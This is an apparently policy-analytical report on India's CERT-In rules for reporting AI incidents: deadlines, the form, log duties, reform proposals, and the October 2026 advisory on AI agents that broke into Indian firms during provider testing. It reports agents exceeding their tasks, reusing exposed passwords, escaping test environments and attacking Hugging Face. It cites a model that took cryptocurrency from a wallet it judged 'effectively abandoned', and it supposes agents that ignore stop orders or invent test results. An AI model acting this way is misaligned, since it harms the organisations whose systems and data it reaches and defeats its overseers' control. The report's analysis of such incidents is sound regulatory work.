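**A credit model wrongly refuses a group of applicants.** A lender's model turns down nearly everyone from certain districts, although people there repay their loans as reliably as anyone else. The lender may be breaking other laws, but it does not have to tell CERT-In, because nobody has gained access to anything, the data is unchanged and the service is running. Agarwal and Nene reach the same conclusion about a telecom model that gives one group of customers worse but still functioning service. They also exclude model drift, in which a model's predictions gradually become less accurate as conditions change.

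The lender may not know at first what kind of event it is dealing with. CIO&Leader's *AI Governance*, an article in a magazine for IT managers, describes a hypothetical chief information officer who notices that approval rates and risk scores have shifted overnight, with no outage or alert. The staff cannot tell whether the cause is drift, bias or something worse, and nobody knows whether they have to report it. The legal definition gives them a partial answer, because it includes suspected events. If the logs show an unfamiliar login shortly before the change, the lender has good reason to report suspected tampering without waiting for proof. An unexplained change in approval rates is probably not enough on its own.

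**A companion chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to hurt herself.** The duty does not apply, because no entry in the annex covers a harmful conversation, even though this may well be the worst of the six events. The best argument for a duty combines the words "threatens public safety" in rule 2(g) with the FAQs' criterion about people's safety, but that criterion only helps to sort incidents that are already in the annex.

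The duty is somewhat wider if the company is an intermediary, because CERT-In says intermediaries must also report unlisted types of cyber security incident, considering their nature, severity and impact. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a chatbot service is an intermediary depends on its nature and what it does, according to the ANI news agency report *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). Even an intermediary would have to report the event only if it were a cyber security incident, and this chatbot has not violated a security policy. It would be different if an intruder had rewritten the chatbot's instructions.

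**An agent disobeys inside its developer's own test environment.** Whether the developer has to report this is unclear and depends on what the agent does. If it ignores an order to stop or invents a test result, the developer has no duty to report, because the agent hasn't gained access to anything. If it takes an employee's real password and reads files outside the test environment, it has gained unauthorised access to the developer's own systems. The developer could reply that it authorised the attempt by building a test to see whether the agent would try this, much as companies hire people to try to break into their networks. That argument works well if the password was a dummy planted as bait, but is much less convincing if it was a real one that nobody meant to include in the test. If the agent gets out of the developer's network and into somebody else's, as happened in the cases behind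 CERT-In's October warning, the duty applies, as it does in the case of the logistics agent.

The ministry's sources were therefore right about agents that break into other systems, mainly because a general entry would cover such a break-in by either an agent or a human. They were wrong if they meant every case of an agent exceeding its task. CERT-In's later guidance has not clearly widened the duty. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reports that the AI audit guidelines of 4 November 2026 call for all AI-related security incidents to be reported within six hours, so the guidelines still concern security. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) notes that they do not name the legal provision behind them. Chambers similarly describes the duty as one to report AI-related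 cybersecurity incidents "where applicable".

### The IIT Madras proposal

The most ambitious Indian proposal for a wider definition comes from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. Raju and Ravindran think CERT-In's reporting rules are insufficient because AI incidents include intangible harms that go beyond conventional cyber threats. They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI component, or its deviation from intended behaviour, leads directly or indirectly to harm. They list nine kinds of harm:

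- injury or damage to health
- financial loss
- damage to reputation
- psychological harm
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- threats to national security
- violations of constitutional rights
- environmental harm
- a mixed group of "AI-enabled harms or cyber incidents", which includes discriminatory outcomes, deepfakes, misinformation and unforeseen behaviour.

The paper also classifies events by severity. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and a near miss is one that could have led to an incident. (Someone reporting an event would probably struggle to tell these apart reliably.) A serious incident involves a death, a serious violation of rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment.

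Raju and Ravindran want an independent ombudsman to run the system, since India has no equivalent of CERT-In for AI incidents. They also suggest that the country's AI Safety Institute could host it. The ombudsman would supervise a federated database, in which sectors and regions would keep their own records and a national database could query them. Companies and the public would submit reports, and software would collect further cases from news articles and legal documents. Sector regulators could fine those responsible or have an AI system taken out of service. The government's AI governance guidelines, published the following month, include a national AI incident database, according to EY's *AI governance guidelines*.

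All six of the invented events could count as AI incidents under this definition. The credit model produces discriminatory outcomes, the chatbot causes psychological harm, and the disobedient agent shows unforeseen behaviour even if it never leaves the test environment. Many trivial events could count too. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours has malfunctioned, and a customer who pays for a wasted taxi ride as a result has suffered a financial loss. The definition would suit a research database, where an extra entry does little damage, but it would be a poor basis for a legal duty, especially as Raju and Ravindran also want to require reporting from organisations that merely use AI in their daily operations.

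### Research on telecoms

Agarwal and Nene propose defining a telecommunications AI incident as any event involving AI in a telecom network or service that leads, intentionally or not, to one of four results: disruption, degradation or manipulation of the network; unauthorised access to its resources or data; bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes; or harm to people, property or the environment.

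Agarwal and Nene illustrate the gap with 12 kinds of incident that are neither security events nor breaches of data protection. For example, a model might schedule network reboots at the busiest time of day, or restore service after an outage in the wrong order, so that the customers with the greatest need wait longest. The examples are plausible, but they are not documented cases. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that evidence on AI failures in Indian telecoms is scarce, which they attribute to the lack of mandatory reporting.

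They accept that rule 2(g) is broad enough to cover a complete network outage caused by an AI system, because the outage impairs availability. The gap they describe is for failures that leave the network running, but badly. Telecom law does not fill this gap. The telecom cybersecurity rules of 2024 have their own six-hour deadline, but it applies to events that pose a risk to "telecom cyber security". The data protection act requires reports only when personal data is compromised.

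Their proposal is more modest than IIT Madras's. They would make reporting mandatory only for high-risk incidents, encourage voluntary reports of others, and give the work to an existing technical body such as the telecom regulator. They also suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith. They chose a sectoral approach partly because, in 2025, they saw no clear prospect of a general AI law in India. That judgement looks less certain now that the ministry has begun to discuss one.

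### How wide the duty should be

The argument for a wider definition is that the present one leaves out some of the worst harms. A company must tell the government about a leaked customer record but not about a chatbot that encouraged a child to hurt herself. Researchers use voluntary databases instead, but Agarwal and Nene found that these are heavily skewed towards North America and Europe, and towards failures that the public can see. A regulator that relies on them will learn little about a model that misjudges loan applications in Bihar without the public noticing.

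CIO&Leader, by contrast, argues that the same AI failure can be critical in a bank and routine in a shop, so a uniform duty would either overwhelm regulators with minor reports or discourage innovation. The magazine believes the government deliberately left "AI incident" undefined for this reason. It offers no evidence for this motive, but the worry about minor reports is sound, because AI systems make mistakes constantly and somebody would have to read the reports.

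The six-hour rule is particularly unsuited to a wide definition of an AI incident. Speed matters for a break-in because the intruder may still be inside, or may be trying the same flaw on other companies. It matters much less for a biased credit model, where finding out whether the refusals were wrong could take weeks of statistical work. CERT-In's expertise is in security, and the threat of prison for breaking its Directions would push companies to report every odd result. It seems better to keep the six-hour duty for security events and create a separate one, with more time and a high threshold, for deaths and other serious harm from AI. Sector regulators could receive those reports. Agarwal and Nene propose a similar arrangement for telecoms.

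For AI agents, CERT-In could make a smaller change by adding an entry to the annex for unauthorised actions by AI systems, including actions that misuse permissions the system already had. The logistics company would then know whether to report the forty cancelled orders.

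## The deadline and the content of a report

An organisation that notices a reportable incident has six hours to tell CERT-In, but its first message can be very short. CERT-In expects the details later and has set no general deadline for them.

### When the six hours begin

Under the 2022 Directions, the six hours run from when an organisation notices an incident or is told of one, regardless of when the incident happened. CERT-In confirmed this in its FAQs, in an answer about incidents that stay undetected for a long time. It said organisations need appropriate controls to detect incidents, but it set no limit on how long detection may take. If an AI agent enters a supplier's server in March and an engineer finds the trace in August, a report within six hours of the discovery is on time.

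The six-hour deadline includes nights, weekends and holidays, so a company that notices an intrusion at 11 p.m. on Saturday has until 5 a.m. on Sunday to report it. Rule 12 of the 2013 Rules requires CERT-In to keep its help desk open 24 hours a day, including on public holidays, according to the Indian law firm Argus Partners.

CERT-In has not defined "noticing", and a company could argue for several different moments. Monitoring software may raise an alert at midnight, a junior engineer may read it at 2 a.m., and the head of security may conclude at noon that someone has broken in. Waiting until noon would be risky, because the legal definition of a cyber security incident includes suspected events. But large companies receive many alerts, most of them false, and it would be odd to say that an organisation has noticed an alert that nobody there has read. The most sensible starting point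 is probably when someone responsible for assessing possible incidents first has good reason to suspect one.

AI makes this harder, because some companies now use AI systems to sort their alerts. Such a system might correctly label an alert as an intrusion at 2 a.m. and open a ticket that no employee reads until 9 a.m. The company could say that it noticed the intrusion at 9 a.m., but a court might not be sympathetic, because the company had chosen to rely on software to detect intrusions.

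The Directions do not restrict who can tell an organisation of an incident, or how. An email from a customer, a security researcher or a journalist would presumably count. If a company's agent has entered someone else's system, the company may well first learn of it from the victim's complaint, and the six hours would then run from that complaint.

### What to send first

CERT-In says in its FAQs that an organisation may report whatever information it has at the time and send the rest "within reasonable time". This is consistent with the Directions, which set a deadline for reporting but do not list what a report must contain. An organisation would probably satisfy the six-hour rule by emailing CERT-In to say that an AI agent has entered a named company's server, that the agent has been stopped and that more information will follow.

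However, under one sentence in the Directions, organisations should provide their system logs to CERT-In "along with reporting of any incident". Read literally, this would mean collecting and sending the logs within six hours too, which could be impossible if the logs are large or the intruder has damaged them. The FAQs suggest that CERT-In does not insist on this. A careful company would still state in its first message which logs it has kept and offer to send them.

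The rest of the information is due within a "reasonable time". Mondaq's *New cyber security directions issued by CERT-In*, a law-firm commentary, points out that the Directions do not define this phrase. The 2013 Rules used it for the first report, so the uncertainty has moved from the first report to the second.

Lawyers also disagree about how many incidents the six-hour deadline applies to. LiveLaw's *How To Comply With CERT-In's New Six-Hour Time Frame* treats the FAQs' four criteria as a threshold for reporting. Linklaters also thought the FAQs seemed to dilute the deadline. However, the FAQs are not binding.

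CERT-In accepts reports by email, fax or toll-free telephone (1800-11-4949). Some incidents also require reports to other bodies. Chambers lists the national centre that protects critical information infrastructure and the Data Protection Board, which handles breaches of personal data.

### What CERT-In does with a report

CERT-In first checks that the report is authentic, according to *Report vulnerabilities to CERT-In*, a page on the Indian public information portal Vikaspedia that credits CERT-In as its source. Staff then analyse the information to decide whether an incident has occurred. If it has, they give it a tracking number, acknowledge the report and assign a team if one is needed. The team helps the organisation identify the incident, contain it, remove its cause and restore normal operation.

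CERT-In only gives advice and does not send anyone to the site. It decides whom to help first based on the severity of the incident and its available resources. A company whose agent is still active in other people's systems should therefore expect that its own staff will have to stop the agent.

CERT-In can take longer to acknowledge a report than companies have to file one. Raju and Ravindran cite its published service standard, which is to acknowledge reports within two working days. A company that reports on a Friday evening might hear nothing until Tuesday. The standard is a reason to doubt that an even shorter deadline for companies would speed up the government's response, although CERT-In may read urgent reports much sooner than it acknowledges them.

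CERT-In can also demand more information, give the organisation directions, or issue an advisory to warn others. Chambers says organisations should send updates as they learn more, and that those running "Protected Systems", computers the government has designated as critical, generally have to prepare a report after the incident on the root cause and the corrective measures. An outside auditor sometimes has to verify the repairs.

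### The incident form, field by field

Two versions of CERT-In's reporting form are in circulation. The newer and shorter one, the *Incident Reporting Form* (2022), follows the list of incident types in the 2022 Directions. The table covers this form's fields, using the earlier example of a logistics company whose agent logs in to a supplier's server with a password it found.

| Field | What the reporter enters | The logistics company's answer |
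|---|---|---|
| Reporter's position | Whether the reporter is the affected entity or is reporting an incident that affects another | It ticks the second box |
| Contact details | Name and role, individual or organisation, telephone, email, address | Straightforward |
| Affected entity | Its name, if it is not the reporter | The supplier |
| Incident type | One of the 20 types in the Directions, or "other" | Unauthorised access. The AI type mainly concerns attacks on AI systems |
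| Importance | Whether the affected system is critical to the organisation's mission | Only the supplier really knows |
| Affected system | Web domain, IP address, operating system, make and model or cloud details, application, location, network and internet provider | Details of the supplier's server, some of which the company may not have. "Model" here means the hardware |
| Description | A brief account in free text | Everything about the AI agent |

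The first field indicates that CERT-In expected some reports from organisations that were not the victims. This supports the view that a company must report when its own agent breaks into someone else's system, but only modestly, because the same field would suit a security researcher reporting voluntarily.

The newer form has no field for the date or time of the incident, or for when the reporter noticed it. CSA-TN's *Incident Reporting Form*, a copy that Tamil Nadu uses for its own cybersecurity team, has none either. Unless the reporter mentions the time in the description, CERT-In cannot tell from the form whether the report met the six-hour deadline.

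According to its notes, the form is also optional and does not have to be signed. A reporter may put the relevant information in the message itself or in any other readable format, and may add information that the form does not mention.

The older version, CERT-In's *Incident Reporting Form*, has 17 numbered items and some mandatory fields. It includes the date and time of the incident, when and how the organisation detected it, whether the problem has happened before, which other agencies the organisation has told and whether it is submitting logs. Optional items cover the suspected source's IP address, the security software in place, the number of computers affected and the steps taken to limit the damage.

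It also has a long checklist of symptoms. Some, such as the unexplained use of privileges or attempts to write to a system, would describe a misbehaving agent quite well. Others are based on human habits, such as "activity during non-working hours or holidays", which is suspicious in an accounts clerk but normal for software that works all night. The suspected source's IP address could also mislead, because an agent on rented servers would appear to come from the cloud company rather than the business running it.

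CERT-In gave up a lot of useful detail by using the shorter form. That is reasonable for a first report during an emergency, but there is no second, longer form to collect the rest.

### What the form does not ask about AI

Both versions of the form mainly describe the attacked computer. This makes sense when the intruder is human, since the victim usually does not know who broke in or what they were trying to do. When an AI agent breaks in, the company running it may have a nearly complete record of the agent, including its instructions and every command it ran. Neither version has a field for this record.

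| Missing detail | Why an investigator would want it | Who is most likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | To warn others using the same model | The company running the agent, or the model provider if it updates the model without notice |
| Instructions given to the agent | To tell a badly worded task from an agent that an attacker has hijacked | The company running the agent |
| The agent's permissions | To see whether it exceeded its access or misused access it already had | The company running the agent |
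| The agent's action log | To find other systems it entered | The company running the agent, sometimes also the provider |
| The human in charge | To reach someone who can explain the task and stop the agent | The company running the agent |
| Whether the behaviour can be reproduced | To tell a rare accident from a fault that will recur elsewhere | Usually the provider, after testing |

The last item is the hardest to supply. Raju and Ravindran list the inability to reproduce an AI system's behaviour as a problem in itself, because it makes it harder for investigators to validate a report and hold someone accountable. A model can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to run the agent many times under the original conditions and count how often it misbehaves. If the agent took the password in three runs out of 200, a company that tried only ten would probably see nothing wrong.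 Hardly anyone could finish such tests in six hours, especially if the supplier's server has changed since the incident.

Raju and Ravindran also argue that ordinary IT incident procedures suit AI badly, because they assume that a system has either failed or not, and leave the response to IT staff. This is persuasive for a model that slowly becomes less accurate or treats some people unfairly, but less so for break-ins, since the agent either entered the supplier's server or did not, and IT staff are the right people to remove it. For the incidents that the duty now covers, CERT-In needs some extra information more than it needs a different procedure.

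A company can put all of it in the description box, but CERT-In cannot easily search or count what different companies write there. The list of incident types makes this worse. The logistics company would tick "unauthorised access", as it would for a human intruder, while a bank would tick the AI box if someone tricked its chatbot. Counting ticks in the AI box would therefore miss many of the cases that worried people in September 2026.

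### The contact person, clocks and logs

The 2022 Directions contain several supporting duties that apply whether or not an organisation has had an incident. Every organisation bound by the Directions must name a contact person and send CERT-In that person's name, job title, office address, email address and telephone numbers. CERT-In sends its information requests and directions to this person.

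Organisations must also synchronise the clocks on all their systems with time servers run by one of two Indian government bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the National Physical Laboratory, or with servers traceable to these. Those with systems in several countries may use another accurate source if it does not deviate from the Indian ones. They don't have to set their clocks to Indian time, but must record the time zone. CERT-In explains in its FAQs that an incident typically involves computers in several organisations, and investigators cannot reconstruct the order of events without accurate times. This matters even more for AI agents, which can take many actions in a few seconds. If the supplier's clock is ten seconds slow, its log may wrongly show the agent inside the server before it had found the password.

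The third duty is to keep logs of all systems securely for a rolling period of 180 days. The FAQs say that organisations should record both successful and unsuccessful events, and give a non-exhaustive list of logs, including those from firewalls, databases, mail servers, applications and remote logins. The list dates from 2022 and does not mention prompts, model outputs or the commands an agent gives to its tools. The phrase "all their ICT systems" is broad enough to include an AI agent but does not settle how much of its activity the company has to record, and a log showing only when the agent started and stopped would be of little use.

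The AI audit guidelines of November 2026 go further. Business Standard reports that they call for prompts and configurations that others can trace and verify.

A period of 180 days may also be too short. In the earlier example, an agent enters a server in March and an engineer finds out in August. If the engineer had found out in October instead, the company could lawfully have deleted the evidence by then.

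CERT-In has been inconsistent about where organisations must keep their logs. The Directions require them to keep logs within Indian jurisdiction. One answer in the FAQs allows storage abroad if the organisation can produce the logs in a reasonable time, but the next says that providers serving users in India must keep them within Indian jurisdiction. Chambers advises that organisations must keep them locally. A foreign model provider that wants to avoid a dispute could keep a copy in India.

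Finally, CERT-In can demand information about an incident in a format and by a deadline it chooses, though only an officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank, a fairly senior civil service grade, can ask for logs. This power largely makes up for the gaps in the form when CERT-In already knows that an AI agent was involved. For example, it could order the logistics company to hand over the model's version, the agent's instructions and its full action log by the next morning. The power helps much less if the first report does not mention AI, because CERT-In would then have no reason to ask for these details.

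The Directions also require data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers and VPNs to keep customers' validated names, contact details, IP addresses and reasons for hiring the service for at least five years after the customer leaves. These records could help CERT-In find out who was running an agent on rented servers. The requirement caused much of the opposition to the Directions.

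### The objections of 2022

The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group for large technology companies, asked the government to extend the deadline from six hours to 72. The commentary on Mondaq also argued that six hours was too short to detect a breach, work out how serious it was and limit the damage, and was out of line with best practices elsewhere. Linklaters called the duty very onerous and expected companies to break it often. This prediction seems to have been right, judging by figures that MediaNama later obtained.

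Critics also worried that early reports may contain errors, because people who have known about an incident for only a few hours often misjudge its cause and extent. The same few specialists may also have to write the report and stop the intruder.

CERT-In responded by allowing incomplete reports. This addresses much of the objection, because a company can report an incident before it understands what happened. But someone still has to recognise within six hours that an event is reportable, which can be difficult when an AI agent has misused permissions it had been given. Larger companies also tend to have lawyers check anything they send to the government, and a short report may need as much checking as a long one.

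On 27 June 2022, just before the Directions were due to take effect, CERT-In gave micro, small and medium enterprises until 25 September to comply. It did not change the six-hour deadline, so since then a firm of five people has had to report as quickly as a bank with an overnight security team. CERT-In's November 2026 AI guidelines likewise contain no relaxed standards for smaller firms that run high-risk or critical systems, according to Hindustan Times.

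Digital rights groups such as the Internet Freedom Foundation were more concerned about the records. India had no general data protection act in 2022, and the Directions required companies to keep large amounts of information about their customers. The industry council objected to the log rule, arguing that stores of logs in India would attract attackers.

CERT-In replied in its FAQs that the Directions did not affect the right to informational privacy. It said it would not collect information from service providers on an ongoing basis, but would request it case by case after incidents. Conventus Law, a legal news site, noted that CERT-In paired this reassurance with a statement that the duty to report overrides confidentiality promises in contracts. Limiting CERT-In's requests also does not protect the records from theft while companies are storing them.

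The privacy objection has become stronger as people have started to confide in chatbots. A firewall log shows when a computer connected, while a full chatbot log may contain a user's medical symptoms or an account of their marriage. If a tighter rule required companies to keep every conversation for 180 days and hand it over with incident reports, it would expose far more than the 2022 critics had in mind. CERT-In could avoid most of this exposure by requiring detailed logs of what agents do to other systems, but not the text of ordinary conversations.

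### Analysis: what tighter rules would gain and cost

The ministry has published no draft, so the three changes considered here are possibilities based on the words "norms, timeframe and content".

CERT-In could shorten the deadline for a first report from six hours to, for example, two. An earlier warning might help other companies if many of them use the same model and an attacker has found a way to hijack it. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annex to Circular on Cyber Security Framework in Banks* is a partial precedent, as it provides for a first report within two to six hours.

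Banks have staff on duty at night, though, and most companies do not. A two-hour limit would produce more false alarms, and more companies would miss it. The gain would also be small while CERT-In allows itself two working days to acknowledge a report. The longest delay often comes before anyone notices an incident, and no reporting deadline can shorten that delay. Requiring companies to monitor their agents would probably save more time than taking four hours off the deadline. A shorter deadline could be useful in a narrow case, where an agent is still active in other people's systems and its operator cannot stop it.

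**Staged reports.** CERT-In could keep the six-hour notice and add, for example, a fuller report after three days and a final one after a month. This would replace the vague "reasonable time" with fixed deadlines and give companies time to test whether they can reproduce an agent's behaviour. It would also partly answer the old objection about poor early reports, because everyone would know the first was provisional. The Reserve Bank already expects updates when a bank's first report is incomplete. Its form includes long-term remedies and a target date for resolving the incident, and banks must fill in every field unless told otherwise.

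Reporting in stages would mean more work for companies and for CERT-In, which is already short of staff. If nobody reads the final reports, companies will soon write them carelessly. A month may also be too short when the company running an agent has to get records from a model provider abroad. A company that expects prosecution or a lawsuit will let its lawyers write the explanation, which may make it less informative. Requiring the later stages only for serious incidents would be a sensible compromise. Reporting in stages seems the most valuable of the three changes.

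**Added AI fields.** If the form included the AI model and version, CERT-In could see, for example, that five unrelated companies had reported the same fault in the same week, which no single company could see from its own records. Filling in these fields would also remind reporters to save evidence, such as the agent's instructions, before someone changes it.

But a form that requires everything at once would be slow to fill in, and a company that rents a chatbot from a supplier may not know which model it uses. Instructions can also contain trade secrets or personal data. The *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023), written by the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology as a model for governments, limits the burden in a well-known way, by arranging the fields in layers. The first layer applies to every incident, the second changes with the type of incident,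 and technical details come after that. In such a form, only people reporting AI incidents would see the AI questions.

The easiest improvement would be to ask every reporter one yes-or-no question about whether an AI system carried out any part of the incident. It would take seconds to answer and would let CERT-In count cases that it now records as ordinary intrusions. Some reporters would answer wrongly, since victims often cannot tell whether a human or an AI agent carried out the attack, so the form should also allow "don't know".

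CERT-In could publish such a form at any time, but while the form remains optional, companies would not have to fill in the new fields and could go on sending two lines by email. Changing the form would not be enough to make the answers compulsory, and the safest way to do that would be to issue a new direction. It would also make sense to ask when the company noticed the incident, though that question is not specific to AI.

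### Who can see the reports

Rule 13 of the 2013 Rules generally stops CERT-In from revealing who reported or suffered an incident. Companies may still choose to publish what happened, and some have to tell customers or other regulators under different laws.

The public therefore usually learns of a report from somebody else. In July 2026, after news of an alleged breach at Tata Electronics that reportedly exposed details of an unreleased iPhone, the IT secretary said, "We are investigating it. It has been reported to CERT-In." The remark, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation*, did not include when the company had sent the report or what was in it.

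CERT-In's exemption from the Right to Information Act has deepened this secrecy. Citizens can still use the Act to ask about alleged corruption or human rights violations, but CERT-In no longer has to answer other requests. The exemption probably made little difference to individual reports, because the Act already allowed agencies to withhold commercial secrets in most cases and rule 13 protected the identities of victims. The greater loss is statistics such as MediaNama's, which identified no company and would have been of little use to an attacker.

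There are good reasons to keep individual reports secret. A company will be franker if its competitors and customers cannot read what it writes, and publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it would help criminals. Supporters of the present system can also argue that others learn from the reports through CERT-In. According to Vikaspedia, the agency correlates the incidents it hears about, draws conclusions and develops security guidelines from them. The Press Information Bureau describes a continuous flow of intelligence and guidance from CERT-In to organisations.

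Advice of this kind tells a company which flaws to repair, but it does not let outsiders check the conclusions or find patterns that CERT-In has missed. This is a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary intrusions. Security specialists have studied stolen passwords and unpatched servers for decades, so CERT-In can usually recognise them. Nobody has comparable experience with agents that exceed their tasks. Researchers who study model behaviour may be better placed than a security agency to explain why an agent acted as it did, but they can't study cases they don't know about.

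Raju and Ravindran suggest a middle course, a database in which staff would verify and anonymise AI incidents. Access would depend on each person's role, with a suitable view for the public. The government has considered something similar for critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes plans for a central database of AI failures in sectors such as telecommunications and power, partly to help policymakers.

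Anonymity is harder for AI than these proposals may suggest. Removing a bank's name from a report on a stolen password usually hides the bank, since India has many banks and they suffer similar thefts. But only a few companies make the leading models, and the model's name is among the most useful facts in a report on a misbehaving agent. If CERT-In published the name, readers could identify the provider. If it left the name out, other users of the model might not realise the warning applied to them.

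CERT-In could publish totals without exposing anyone, including the number of reports it receives from organisations, the share that arrive within six hours of the incident being noticed and the share that involve an AI agent. It would currently struggle to produce the two shares, because its form doesn't record when the incident was noticed or whether an AI agent was involved.

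## The AI agents that reached Indian systems during testing

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In disclosed that AI model providers had told it their agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents had read business records, some containing personal data, and none of the organisations had noticed. The cases bear on a claim made 24 days earlier by IT ministry sources, who said that an obligation to report AI incidents already existed. According to *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, this was India's first official account of such an event.

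### What CERT-In disclosed

CERT-In described the cases in advisory CIAD-2026-0049, which it rated critical. It said it had recently received multiple voluntary disclosures from model providers, each made after an internal review. In all the disclosed cases, the agents had gone beyond what their tasks authorised. They got into the systems using login details and connection settings that had been left exposed, and some reused an exposed credential in a separate operation.

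CERT-In also warned in the advisory about criminals who use AI agents to attack Indian companies. Those cases come at the end of this section because they have a different cause and CERT-In found them differently.

CERT-In refers to "research and evaluation activity on the internet", which suggests that the providers had let at least some of the agents under test go online. If so, the Indian cases may differ from the best-known case of the summer, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

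CERT-In calls all the events in the advisory "cyber incidents in which the attacker was an AI agent". It therefore agrees with the ministry's sources that a break-in by an agent is a cyber incident, and it evidently doesn't think an attack requires human intent. A court would not have to follow an advisory on either point, but a company would now find it hard to persuade CERT-In that its agent's break-in was just a software fault.

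In India, a provider would have a weak argument if it claimed that using a password left in public is not unauthorised access. CERT-In's explanation of unauthorised access includes access through poor controls, and the agency used the words "unauthorized access" for these very cases. The provider also could not have authorised the access by setting the test, because only the owner of a system can authorise access to it. One of OpenAI's own models produced an argument similar to the provider's in a test on 26 June, when it made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning treated the money as "effectively abandoned" because anyone could find the wallet's details.

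### What is not public

CERT-In published very little about the individual cases.

| Question | What CERT-In has made public |
|---|---|
| How many providers reported? | More than one, since it uses the plural, but no number |
| Which providers? | No names |
| How many organisations did the agents reach? | More than one, but no number |
| Which organisations or sectors? | No names and no sectors |
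| When did the agents enter? | No dates |
| When did the providers tell CERT-In? | "Recently" |
| What did the agents read? | Business records, including personal data and confidential material, but not how many records or whose |
| Do the organisations know now? | No information |

The Press Trust of India's story from the next morning, carried in The New Indian Express as *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), matches the advisory but adds none of the missing details. Some other accounts are less exact. For example, Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says that "most" of the companies were unaware of the intrusions, but CERT-In said that none of them detected the access.

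Nothing published connects OpenAI or Anthropic to the Indian cases, though they are the obvious candidates because both have disclosed that their models hacked outside systems in 2026. The Straits Times counts at least four such disclosures from Anthropic. In the same week, OpenAI added to its public list of incidents a case in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, but it didn't name the government. That data is a poor match for the business records CERT-In described.

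In *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, Deshmukh (2026) translated into Japanese an analysis from The Hindu, an Indian newspaper. The newspaper reviewed the official statements of leading AI companies and found none that mentioned Indian systems. It wanted CERT-In to name the companies responsible for every reported intrusion, and it wanted the IT ministry to investigate.

Rule 13 of the 2013 Rules protects the identities of those who report or suffer incidents, which makes it hard for CERT-In to name anyone. But CERT-In could probably have used the rule's exceptions to say more. It could certainly have published the number of cases, the sectors and the months in which they happened, which would have been unlikely to identify anyone. The providers are free to name themselves, but none has so far.

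There is a reasonable case for withholding the victims' names, at least until they have changed their passwords. The case for withholding the providers' names is weaker. Providers may be slower to report incidents if they expect to be named, but other organisations would want to know whose agents to look for in their logs.

### Victims who do not notice

The 2022 Directions almost certainly applied to the Indian organisations that the agents reached. But these organisations had nothing to report, because they had not noticed an incident and nobody had told them of one. An agent could have read a company's records for weeks without the company breaking the reporting rule.

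They understandably missed it. A visitor with a valid password looks much like an employee, and reading a file doesn't change it, stop any system from working or remove any money.

Victims can sometimes detect an agent, however. HCAMag's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had identified unauthorised access to some of its internal datasets, and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. But Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual expertise in AI, and a whole group of agents targeted it. A mid-sized manufacturer would have found it much harder to detect a few unobtrusive intrusions into its customer database.

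India's newer AI audit guidelines, of November 2026, would not have helped much. Business Standard reports that they call for continuous monitoring, but they cover the security of a company's own AI systems. The organisations in these cases may not have used any AI, and they needed to monitor ordinary accounts and databases.

Once a provider or CERT-In tells an organisation what happened, the organisation has six hours to report the incident. If CERT-In told it, the organisation would have to report the incident back to the agency. That report could still be useful, because the organisation knows what was in the records and may have logs of other visits.

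It is not known whether anyone has told the victims. If the providers notified only CERT-In and it has not passed the message on, the victims do not know about the breaches, and some of the exposed passwords may still work. The Hindu raised this possibility, pointing out that OpenAI had first reported its Australian case privately, by email to a single government agency. In July OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly" about the other websites its agents had used in the Hugging Face incident. That is the right practice, but the promise covered only those sites, and OpenAI made it after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident publicly.

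The people whose data the agents read are in an even worse position, because they depend on the organisation finding out first. An AI model has to receive a record's text to read it, so copies of the personal data probably passed into the providers' systems and may have stayed in their test logs. CERT-In's account of the disclosures does not cover whether the providers kept or deleted them.

### Whether the providers had to report

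Because the victims were unaware, only the providers could have made the first report. CERT-In called their reporting "voluntary", and may believe that the law did not require it. But people also use the word for coming forward before being asked, even when there was a duty to do so, as when a taxpayer makes a voluntary disclosure of hidden income on which tax was already due. CERT-In may also have chosen a polite word to encourage other providers to report.

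The 2022 Directions suggest that AI providers have a duty to report, since they do not limit reporting to victims. A provider that finds in its own records that its agent entered an Indian company's database has noticed unauthorised access.

This argument could fail if the systems were outside India, because the Information Technology Act covers conduct abroad only if it involves a computer in India. CERT-In wrote of "Indian ICT assets" and the live systems of Indian organisations, but an Indian company may well keep its database on a rented server in Singapore. If an agent running in California entered that server, the victim would be an Indian company, but no computer in India would be involved. CERT-In would no doubt still claim authority, but its legal position would be much weaker.

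The Directions seem to have required the providers to report any access to computers in India, though it is less clear that CERT-In agrees. In describing the disclosures, CERT-In did not mention the Directions or the six-hour deadline, or say how long each provider waited after its review. If CERT-In tried to prosecute a provider for reporting such a case late, the provider's lawyers would quote the advisory in its defence.

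The ministry's sources said in September that "an obligation to report exists" for incidents of this kind, but in October CERT-In, an agency under the same ministry, described the reports as voluntary. Both statements could be true if the sources meant that only the Indian organisations had to report, though those organisations did not know they had anything to report. Both could also be true if CERT-In only meant that the providers had not waited to be asked. Either way, there is no public evidence that anyone reported these incidents because the law required it.

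*What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the response as an early test of whether India and the United States can manage the risks of frontier AI together. This assumes that the providers are American, which is likely but unconfirmed. If they are, India would get answers from them much more easily with Washington's help than by threatening their managers with prison in India.

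### How much depends on the provider's own review

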